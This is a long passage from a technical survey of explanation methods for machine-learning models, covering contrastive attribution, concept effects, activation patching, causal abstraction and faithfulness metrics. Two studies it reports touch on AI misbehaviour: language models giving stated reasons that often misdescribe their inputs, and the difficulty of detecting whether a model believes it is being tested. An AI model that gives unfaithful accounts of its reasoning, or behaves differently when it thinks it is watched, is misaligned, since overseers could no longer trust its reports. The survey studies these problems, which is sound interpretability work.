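They first tested these methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Grammar requires "themselves" because of "teenagers", so a good explanation should highlight "teenagers". The contrastive versions generally did this better than the ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the predicted one. However, this test assumes that the model follows the grammatical rule, so it partly measures plausibility.

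In a second experiment, ten graduate students made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Accuracy was 64.0% with the ordinary gradient method and 65.6% with its contrastive version, and 63.1% with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The gains from contrastive explanations were statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, the students were right about half the time with any of the methods.

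### Keeping only what separates two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the same idea inside the model. A neural classifier commonly turns its input into a list of numbers, *h*, and then computes each class's score by multiplying *h* by that class's weights, *w*. The fact therefore leads the foil by *u* · *h*, where

*u* = *w*(fact) − *w*(foil)

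Any part of *h* at right angles to *u* adds equally to both scores. Projecting *h* onto *u* removes that part and keeps the rest:

*C*(*h*) = [(*u* · *h*) / (*u* · *u*)] *u*

In the example of the lender with three outputs, the applicant has both marks, so *h* is (1, 1). The weights are (5, 2) for refusal and (5, 0) for review, so *u* is (0, 2). The projection is (0, 1), which leaves only the inquiries. If the foil is the smaller loan instead, *u* is (5, 0) and only the delinquency remains.

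The projection doesn't show which words or concepts in the input put that information into *h*. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues remove a word or concept and measure how the model's preference between the two classes changes:

*p*(fact) / [*p*(fact) + *p*(foil)] − *p*′(fact) / [*p*′(fact) + *p*′(foil)]

Here *p* is a probability before the removal and *p*′ is the same probability afterwards.

They applied this to a model that reads short biographies and assigns each person one of 27 professions. Masking names and pronouns lowered the model's preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, but its preference for "paralegal" over "composer" by only 0.02. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. The model seems to use gender mainly to distinguish professions that involve similar work but have different proportions of men. This would be hard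 to see from a single importance score for "she".

They also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models are known to rely on whether the two sentences share words. Removing information about shared words lowered the model's preference for "follows" over "neither" by 0.433, but its preference for "follows" over "contradicts" by only 0.006.

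This way of removing a concept erases only information that a linear classifier could find in *h*. If the prediction doesn't change, the model may still have used the concept at an earlier stage. The method also handles only one foil at a time.

### Grammatical gender in speech translation

The English sentence "I am curious" can be translated into Italian with "curioso" (masculine) or "curiosa" (feminine). The words don't indicate the speaker's gender, but the voice might influence a system that translates directly from speech. To find out which sounds affect the choice, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, mask parts of a recording's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and measure how the probabilities of the two forms change.

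They found that subtracting probabilities works badly when the model gives one form a much higher probability than the other. Suppose masking a sound lowers the probability of "curiosa" from 0.90 to 0.45 and that of "curioso" from 0.01 to 0.005. The difference measure gives that sound an attribution of 0.445, even though the feminine form is still 90 times as likely as the masculine. The relative measure used by Jacovi and colleagues gives it 0. For translations into French, maps made with the difference measure correlated at 0.93 with non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for the relative measure. Subtracting log-probabilities would also avoid the problem in this example, so the problem is the probability scale rather than subtraction itself.

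Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked parts of each recording. When they deleted the top 2% as ranked by the difference measure, the model produced one of the two forms in under 20% of cases, so the deletion had mostly destroyed the word itself. When they deleted the top 20% as ranked by the relative measure, the model still produced one of the forms in over 30% of cases. Among the cases where one of the two forms survived, deleting the top 5% changed more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine ones, but only about 30% of masculine forms ever became feminine.

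A follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), looked at what the deleted parts contained. For the more accurate of two kinds of model, the most important English word was "I" in 36% to 46% of cases where the gender flipped, depending on the language. The model apparently uses "I" to connect the adjective to the speaker's voice. The maps gave more weight to higher frequencies than to pitch, which earlier researchers had assumed was the main clue. These higher frequencies help listeners identify vowels and also differ between men's and women's voices. Pitch may still contribute, because almost every successful deletion also removed some of it.

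The follow-up also helps explain why masculine forms rarely flipped. When the researchers removed all the audio, this model gave the masculine form an average of 74% to 81% of the probability shared by the two forms. If masculine is the default, no sound in the recording explains that default, just as no feature of the loan application explains a starting score of −1 for review. An explanation of "why masculine rather than feminine?" should therefore include the model's default as well as the features of the input.

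### Definitions from causal models and logic

In his later paper, Miller formalizes Lipton's account by defining a contrastive cause as a pair of sets of values for the same variables. The values in the first set form part of a cause of the fact. The second set gives those variables different values, which would form part of a cause of the foil in some possible situation. In his table of arthropods, a bee differs from a fly in having a stinger and four wings instead of two.

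Miller treats questions such as "Why did you refuse me but accept my neighbour?" separately, because both outputs actually happened. He knew of no AI research on them. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer for models that can be written as logical formulas. The answer has three parts: what is distinctive about the first case, what is distinctive about the second, and what they share. For each case, the distinctive part and the shared part must together guarantee the output, and the whole answer must be as short as possible.

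Suppose the first lender's refused applicant has a neighbour with all the same marks except a short credit history. The neighbour's score is −0.5, so the lender approves them. One of the shortest explanations for the different decisions is that both people have high card use and a delinquency, but only the applicant has a short history. The inquiries could replace the delinquency in this explanation. Either version is more informative than naming the short history alone, which would not have led to a refusal without the other marks.

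Geibinger and colleagues also define an answer for a single case and an imagined foil. When the case is fully described, one version of this definition gives one of the smallest minimal change sets. For the refused applicant, that is either the short history or the high card use. So the contrastive and counterfactual accounts can give the same answer when there are only two outputs.

### Supplying the fact that a rejected candidate lacked

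Language models can also give contrastive explanations in words. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests whether such explanations match the models' behaviour. The models chose between several candidates with short profiles, then said which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ruled out a 1921 film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a false death date for the director and asked again, the model switched to that film.

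A model could also switch because any new sentence disturbs it. Rastogi therefore repeated each question with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, and with each of the two sentences added to a candidate that the model had not mentioned. In a fifth version, with no change, the models always repeated their original choices.

The main experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows odds ratios, each with a *p*-value corrected for the study's twelve tests. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

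| Comparison | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected candidate | 3.57 (*p* = 0.021) | 2.13 (*p* = 0.149) |
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, added to the unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (*p* = 0.243) | 4.40 (*p* = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, rejected vs unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (*p* = 0.243) | 2.04 (*p* = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected vs unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (*p* = 0.349) | 4.00 (*p* = 0.0008) |

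In 25 cases, the model switched to the rejected candidate when given the missing fact but not when given the irrelevant sentence, and in 7 cases the reverse happened. This ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and the result holds when any one of the three models is left out. But the net difference is only 18 cases out of about 380, so in the great majority the missing fact had no more effect than the irrelevant sentence.

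Rastogi designed the study to detect an effect of the missing fact on the unmentioned candidate when there were four candidates. Such an effect would have suggested that the fact influenced the models wherever it appeared, but it was not significant after correction. With six candidates, the effect remained significant after correction, but that result depended on one model, Mistral-7B. In a further experiment with three other models, none of the four comparisons was significant, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

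The strongest result, which is unrelated to the stated reason, came from tests with six candidates. Adding the same irrelevant sentence to a candidate switched the model's choice to it much more often when that candidate was the rejected one than when it was the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate may have been the runner-up, so that a small change was enough to put it ahead. It started with about twice the probability of the unmentioned candidate, but there were too few data to tell whether this explains the effect.

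The sentences with the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones. Among the third of cases where the two were most similar in naturalness, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A date can also change which candidate is the right answer, and Rastogi could not rule this out for most of the questions about dates. An early version of the program that read the models' answers mistook a rejected candidate for the chosen one in 17% of the responses that could be checked, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

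The study therefore gives weak evidence that the stated reasons had some influence, and Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether they caused the original choices. Some of the reasons clearly misdescribed the input. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact the profile actually contained.

### Choosing the foil

The main weakness of contrastive explanation is that someone has to choose the foil, and people who ask "why?" seldom mention one. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton reportedly said, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

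Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people work out which foil a questioner intends. About 50 participants read 15 short stories, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose which of three foils the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was most similar to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what was likely to happen next. People seem to look for the alternative that the questioner would have expected, given what they now know.

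Language models did this less reliably. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two small models did so in 6 and 5, about what guessing would give. Newer models may do better, but each story offered only three foils, and real questions have many more. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

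Explaining a language model's mistake is harder because it requires a foil for one particular word. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first word or symbol where each answer went wrong, and for an alternative that would have set it right. They found a clear pair for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. When there is a pair, the attribution can be useful. For example, one small model used a comma although the user had forbidden them, and the attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma. In a larger model, that word clearly did count against it. Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained even with a suitable foil.

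The developer must also decide whether to count the model's own earlier words as features. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that these words are both outputs of the model and inputs to its next prediction. Crediting them makes sense if the question is only about the next word, but to explain how the prompt led to the whole answer, the attribution must be traced back to the prompt.

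The lender with three outputs could use its choice of foil to hide the role of the delinquency, by truthfully explaining only why it refused the applicant rather than reviewing the application. With so few outputs, the remedy is to explain the decision against every foil or to let the applicant choose one. A language model has far too many foils for that, but many of them may share an explanation. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 possible foils by which words in the text led the model to predict the actual word instead. When the actual word was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself", so a single explanation could cover all four.

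## Tracing causes through concepts and internal parts

Suppose two networks each add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One adds *x* and *y* first, and the other adds *y* and *z* first. They give the same output for every input, so they have the same Shapley values and minimal change sets, and the same features favour one output over another. No experiment on inputs and outputs can show that the networks compute the sum differently.

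Researchers have tried two ways of looking beyond single input features. Some measure how a concept, such as bad service in a restaurant review, affects the model's prediction. Others intervene on the values inside the network, which is the only way to tell the two adding networks apart.

### The effect of a concept

"The waiter ignored us" and "we waited an hour for menus" both describe bad service but share hardly any words, so attributions to single words can't easily show how much bad service lowered a predicted rating. The causal effect of a concept is the change in the model's score when the concept changes and the rest of the situation stays the same:

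effect = *f*(review with good service) − *f*(same review with bad service)

A concept's correlation with a model's predictions can be very different from its causal effect on them. Suppose a model predicts four stars if a review praises the food and one star if it criticises the food, and ignores the service. Of 100 reviews, 40 praise both, 40 criticise both, 10 praise only the food and 10 praise only the service. The average prediction is 3.4 stars for reviews that praise the service and 1.6 for those that criticise it. The 1.8-star gap exists only because good food and good service usually go together. Changing what any one review says about the service would not change the model's prediction.

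In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers do this kind of rewriting on 2,299 OpenTable reviews, changing only what was said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. In a simplified example, a "rude waiter" becomes a "friendly waiter" while the lobster and the decor stay excellent. The result was 15,089 texts, each given star ratings by five people. The team also trained BERT, a language model, to predict the ratings. The table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

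| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of numbers well aligned, and the order is the same. But the effect of service on BERT is almost one and a half times its effect on people.

They then tested whether six explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. As a baseline, they found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compared the model's score for it with the score for the original. Most methods did worse than this baseline, and none clearly beat it. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the baseline used the direction of the change and several of the methods did not.

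An edited review is also only a guess at what the customer would have written if the evening had gone better. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating both texts. It starts with a causal model in which, for example, a job applicant's gender affects their education and work experience. A program draws a value for each concept, and the language model GPT-4o turns the values into a personal statement, using a given persona and template. The program then changes the applicant's gender and recalculates everything that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same persona and template. The effect of gender therefore includes its effect through education, whereas CEBaB holds the other aspects fixed.

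The best method on LIBERTy matches each text with similar ones, using a network trained on the same prediction task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered pairs of effects correctly about 74% of the time. Another method, which has a language model rewrite the text, had an error of 0.55 and ordered pairs correctly only 49% of the time, about chance. It had done better than matching on CEBaB, and Toker and colleagues suggest this is because language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB treats as the truth. LIBERTy may instead favor matching, since the matching methods choose from texts that the same program and GPT-4o produced.

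Concept effects can also help an auditor check whether a model uses race. In the personal statements, changing race affected GPT-4o's predictions less than those of the three models trained on the data. Toker and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's alignment training. But in their simulated interviews with nurses about workplace violence, race affected GPT-4o more than it affected any of the other four models, so an auditor should measure the effect on the task in question.

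*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses concept effects to judge the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model's self-explanations are faithful if they often mention the concepts with large effects and rarely mention those with negligible effects.

### Copying one internal value

The values inside a network are its activations. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think that one location in the network, *L*, holds *x* + *y*. We can test this as follows:

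1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store the activation at *L*.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation at *L* with the stored one.
4. Let the network finish and read the output.

If *L* holds *x* + *y*, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. If *L* holds only *x*, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. But the output is also 12 if *L* holds *y* + *z*, since 1 + 11 = 12, so this swap doesn't distinguish between the two orders of addition. Copying from (7, 5, 4) instead would, because the output is 15 if *L* holds *x* + *y* and 10 if it holds *y* + *z*.

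Geiger and colleagues compare patching with two other ways of studying activations. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from the activations, but it can find information that the network never uses. An attribution to *L* measures how much *L* contributed, but doesn't identify what *L* holds. Patching tests both what *L* holds and whether the network uses it.

The direction of copying determines whether patching tests necessity or sufficiency. Suppose a network computes the first lender's score, with 4*HU* held in internal part *A* and 3*D* + 2.5*I* in part *B*. Copying *A* from the clean application into the refused one tests whether the refusal needed *A*'s value. Copying *A* from the refused application into the clean one tests whether that value is enough to cause a refusal. The last row of the table shows the same tests for the lender that adds 7 points for a delinquency,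 recent inquiries or both.

| Part copied | From clean into refused | From refused into clean |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | −0.5, approve: needed | −2, approve: not enough |
| *B* | −2, approve: needed | −0.5, approve: not enough |
| Part that holds *D*, 7-point lender | 1, refuse: not needed | 1, refuse: enough |

Someone who copied only from the refused application into the clean one would conclude that neither *A* nor *B* mattered. Someone who copied only in the other direction would miss the delinquency at the 7-point lender.

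Both results also depend on the rest of the run. *A*'s value isn't enough for a refusal in a clean application, but it is enough in one that already has a delinquency, where the score becomes 1. "Enough" is therefore a weaker claim here than for a sufficient set.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part. Researchers can rarely test every change, so they test many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

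Suppose our algorithm adds *x* and *y* first, but the network stores *y* + *z* at *L*. The table shows four swaps into a run on (1, 2, 3).

| Copied from | Algorithm's output | Network's output | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| (7, 5, 4) | 15 | 10 | No |
| (2, 2, 2) | 7 | 5 | No |
| (2, 8, 9) | 13 | 18 | No |

The accuracy is 25%, although the network adds correctly every time when nobody intervenes.

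Real networks usually spread a quantity over many neurons, so researchers rotate the space of activations and look for directions that behave like the algorithm's variables. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, did this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, between 1 and 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. In between, they could locate every partial sum with intermediate accuracy, which was highest for *x* + *y*, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and reaches *z* last.

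An algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step scored 100% at every layer. This score isn't very informative, because any part of the model that carries everything the output depends on would pass the same test. Pîslar and colleagues instead combine several algorithms and let each account for different inputs. The user must then choose between explaining more inputs and explaining fewer more accurately.

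Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every" and "not". BERT got 88% of the test right, and its activations partly matched a logical algorithm that combines the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

### Attribution graphs

Testing for causal abstraction requires proposing an algorithm first. An attribution graph instead starts from the network and shows, for a single prompt, which internal components contributed to which others and to the output. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each helps represent many concepts, so researchers at Anthropic trained a replacement model that imitates the original but has more readable components.

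*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In their graph of the model's computation, a component for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". To check whether this component affected the answer, the researchers suppressed it and activated one for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

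The components came from the replacement model, but Claude itself produced the answer, so the swap would probably not have had the predicted effect if the graph had misrepresented this step in Claude. Still, the result confirms only the step the researchers tested. The graph leaves out anything in Claude's computation that the replacement failed to copy, and a replacement can give the right outputs without working the same way. Each graph also takes a lot of human effort and covers only one prompt, so the method is not yet a practical way to explain every decision of a model with millions of users.

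### Several explanations can pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether more than one explanation can pass these causal tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Theirs was small enough for them to list all its sub-networks.

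Méloux and colleagues found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, and on average they could interpret each one as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. They also tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Many of these matches place the same algorithm in different neurons. The researchers count those as incompatible too, so the totals exaggerate the disagreement over which algorithm the network uses. But both algorithms scored 100%, so a perfect score does not single out one algorithm.

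The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks, but nobody can list all the possible explanations of a model that large.

The refused applicant's three minimal change sets are all true, so having several is harmless. But two algorithms proposed for the same network are rival accounts of the steps it took. One reply is that this conflict doesn't matter if both accounts let us predict and control the network, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. This reply works for a developer who only wants to change the network's behaviour, but not for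 someone who wants to know which steps it took.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since one extra component seems an arbitrary reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues find it more promising to require an explanation to account for the whole network and give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out.

### When the mapping does the work

Rotation is a fairly restrictive way to match activations to variables, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the mapping, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They also assume that:

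- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation then identifies the input that produced it. A flexible enough mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and insert an activation that leads to that output, so the mapping, rather than the network, implements the algorithm.

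Sutter and colleagues show the effect on a task in which a network must determine whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain different ones. With rotations, the accuracy of an algorithm that compares the items in each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were no longer stored there in an accessible form. With flexible mappings, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared. Flexible mappings also matched an algorithm to language models too small to do the task it describes, and even to untrained ones.

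The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. One algorithm, which copies the first item before doing anything else, stayed at about 50% with every mapping Sutter and colleagues trained. They suspect their flexible mapping was not flexible enough.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, since the mapping allows control over the network. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can do the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, they should also manage with arrows once they can tell up from down. A mapping fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason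 to expect this.

Testing a mapping on new inputs seems the right standard, but those inputs have to differ in kind from the ones used to train it. Sutter and colleagues tested flexible mappings on inputs held out from training, and the mappings still did well. Researchers also can't simply require the mapping to be a rotation, because some small networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate.

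### Criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose four criteria for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level:** it is about the network itself, not about the system around it, such as the method for sampling outputs.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to output.
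- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that we can test.

The minimal change sets for the refused loan are about the model and easy to test, but they include no chain of steps, while the Dallas graph does. Whether the graph is ontic depends on whether the replacement model's components correspond to anything in Claude.

A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. "Add *x* and *y*, then add *z*" is behaviourally faithful to both adding networks, but explanatorily faithful to only one.

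The companion paper also argues that each network has a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour. The XOR results don't refute this, because there could be one true account that the available tests can't distinguish from the alternatives. But the results make it hard to know when anyone has found that account.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two research teams published inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid. To choose between such explanations, they recommend considering further virtues, especially simplicity, success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

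log *P*(data | explanation) − complexity

An unrestricted mapping does badly by this standard because we can adjust it to fit almost any algorithm. But the standard depends on how we measure complexity. We could count the things an explanation posits, or measure the length of its description or of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank two explanations differently.

### Descriptions in words

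In 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English. One copy of a model receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

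Šekrst and Geld argue that this test shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. In their example, the first part of a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part states that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only by how far the new words moved the rebuilt activation.

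Anthropic's own experiments support this. Deleting a true claim about the input text from a description worsened the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting one on an unrelated subject, as we would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. These trends were noisy. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training.

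The best opposing evidence comes from editing the descriptions. When Claude was writing a couplet, one description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words identified something that affects the output, but they point out that the model's response to this intervention showed this, not the reconstruction score.

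Their argument doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false, and Anthropic recommends treating them as hypotheses to check in other ways. These checks are hardest where the descriptions would be most valuable, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model believes it is being tested. Descriptions that mention this belief become less common when researchers make the test prompts more realistic, but an activation that only reflected how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

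## Testing faithfulness by removing and keeping features

Each kind of explanation implies a different claim about the model, and each claim suggests its own test.

| Explanation | Implied claim | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Changing these features moves the score by these amounts | Change some features and compare the predicted movement with the actual one |
| Top-k list, read as what the output depended on | Without these features the score would be much lower | Remove them and see how far the score falls |
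| Top-k list, read as what was enough | These features support the output by themselves | Keep only them and see how much of the score survives |
| Counterfactual explanation | This change would have altered the output | Make the change and see whether the output changes |
| Account of internal steps | This part of the network holds this quantity | Intervene on the part and compare the result with the prediction |

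A method usually does best on the test that resembles its own definition, so the choice of test partly determines which method ranks highest. A program that searches for counterfactual explanations runs the model on each candidate before reporting it, so its answers can hardly fail the test for counterfactuals. The calculations below show the same pattern for attributions.

### Removing or keeping a short list

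DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two tests for short lists. Let *s*(*x*) be the score for the model's output on the input *x*, and let *R* be the listed features. Then

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score fell a long way without the listed features. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, since the score then fell only a little when those features were kept and everything else was removed.

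The refused applicant has a short credit history (*H*), high card use (*U*), a delinquency (*D*) and recent inquiries (*I*), and a score of 3.5. Removing one of these marks means setting it to the reference value of 0.

| Two-item list | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H*, *U* | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 5.5 |
| *H*, *D* or *U*, *D* | −3.5 | 7 | −3 | 6.5 |
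| *H*, *I* or *U*, *I* | −3 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 7 |
| *D*, *I* | −2 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

The best list by comprehensiveness is *H* and *D* or, equally, *U* and *D*, because removing either *H* or *U* takes away the 4 points they produce together, and *D* is worth more than *I*. The best list by sufficiency is *D* and *I*, because each adds its points without needing another mark. A third test is to list the two marks whose individual removal lowers the score most, which are *H* and *U*. This pair has the worst comprehensiveness of all, since removing the second mark lowers the score no further. The three tests give three different lists for the same refusal, although all the calculations are correct.

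Even the list that scores best on sufficiency is not sufficient for a denial, because an applicant with only *D* and *I* would get the loan. The test measures only how much of the score remains, relative to a clean record.

ERASER contains seven collections of texts in which people have marked the passages that support each label. To turn attributions into a list, DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-ranked words as people marked on average, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, where the score is a probability, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings.

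The benchmark also separates faithfulness from plausibility. Attention weights determine how a network combines information from different words. On reports of medical trials, rankings by these weights matched the passages people had marked far better than LIME's rankings did. But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random rankings. The model was poor at this task and no ranking scored above 0.05, so this is weak evidence against attention in general, but it shows that a ranking can look right to people without identifying words that affect the model's score. DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and offered their tests as a starting point.

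It is possible to search directly for a list of features that scores well on these tests. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) typically allowed each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Trying random lists and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. This is unsurprising, since the search chooses a list by its test score, while LIME fits a linear model. The list it finds is a better explanation only for a reader who wants to know which words could support the output on their own.

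### Deletion and insertion curves

Both tests require someone to choose the length of the list. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid this by testing a whole ranking of pixels. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels from the most to the least important and plot the probability of the predicted class. For the insertion curve, they start from an image without detail and add pixels in the same order. The result is the area under each curve:

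deletion = ∫₀¹ *p*(*x* without its top fraction *q*) d*q*

insertion = ∫₀¹ *p*(top fraction *q* of *x* alone) d*q*

A low deletion area and a high insertion area indicate a good explanation. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27, which it interprets to mean that the model stops recognizing the albatross once about 27% of the pixels are removed. This interpretation is exact only if the predicted probability stays near 1 and then drops suddenly to 0, because a gradual decline can give the same area.

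The credit model has five points on each curve, from no marks removed or added to all four. Averaging the score over them gives these results:

| Order of marks | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, *I*, *H*, *U* (by Shapley value) | −2 | −1.3 |
| *H*, *U*, *D*, *I* (by effect of single removal) | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| *H*, *D*, *I*, *U* | −2.5 | −2.4 |

The third order is the best possible for deletion and almost the worst for insertion. The Shapley order is the best possible for insertion because the two marks that have an effect only together come last.

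For images, the results also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may classify an oval region revealed on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp edges. They use plain grey for deletion because a good network can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are reasonable, but they give the two curves different reference inputs.

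### Comparing predicted and actual changes

A ranking ignores the size of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves with a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = E[ ( *δ* · *φ* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *δ*)] )² ]

Here *δ* is a random change to subtract from the input, *φ* is the list of attributions, and *δ* · *φ* is the fall in the score that the attributions predict. The square brackets contain the actual fall. E is the average over the changes the tester considers relevant. An infidelity of 0 is perfect.

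The tester's choice of changes to the input can determine which explanation scores as most faithful. In the credit model, the tester could remove one of the four marks at a time, with each equally likely to be chosen, or remove all four together.

| Attributions to *H*, *U*, *D*, *I* | Infidelity, one mark at a time | Infidelity, all four together |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3, 2.5 (effects of single removal) | 0 | 16 |
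| 2, 2, 3, 2.5 (Shapley values) | 2 | 0 |

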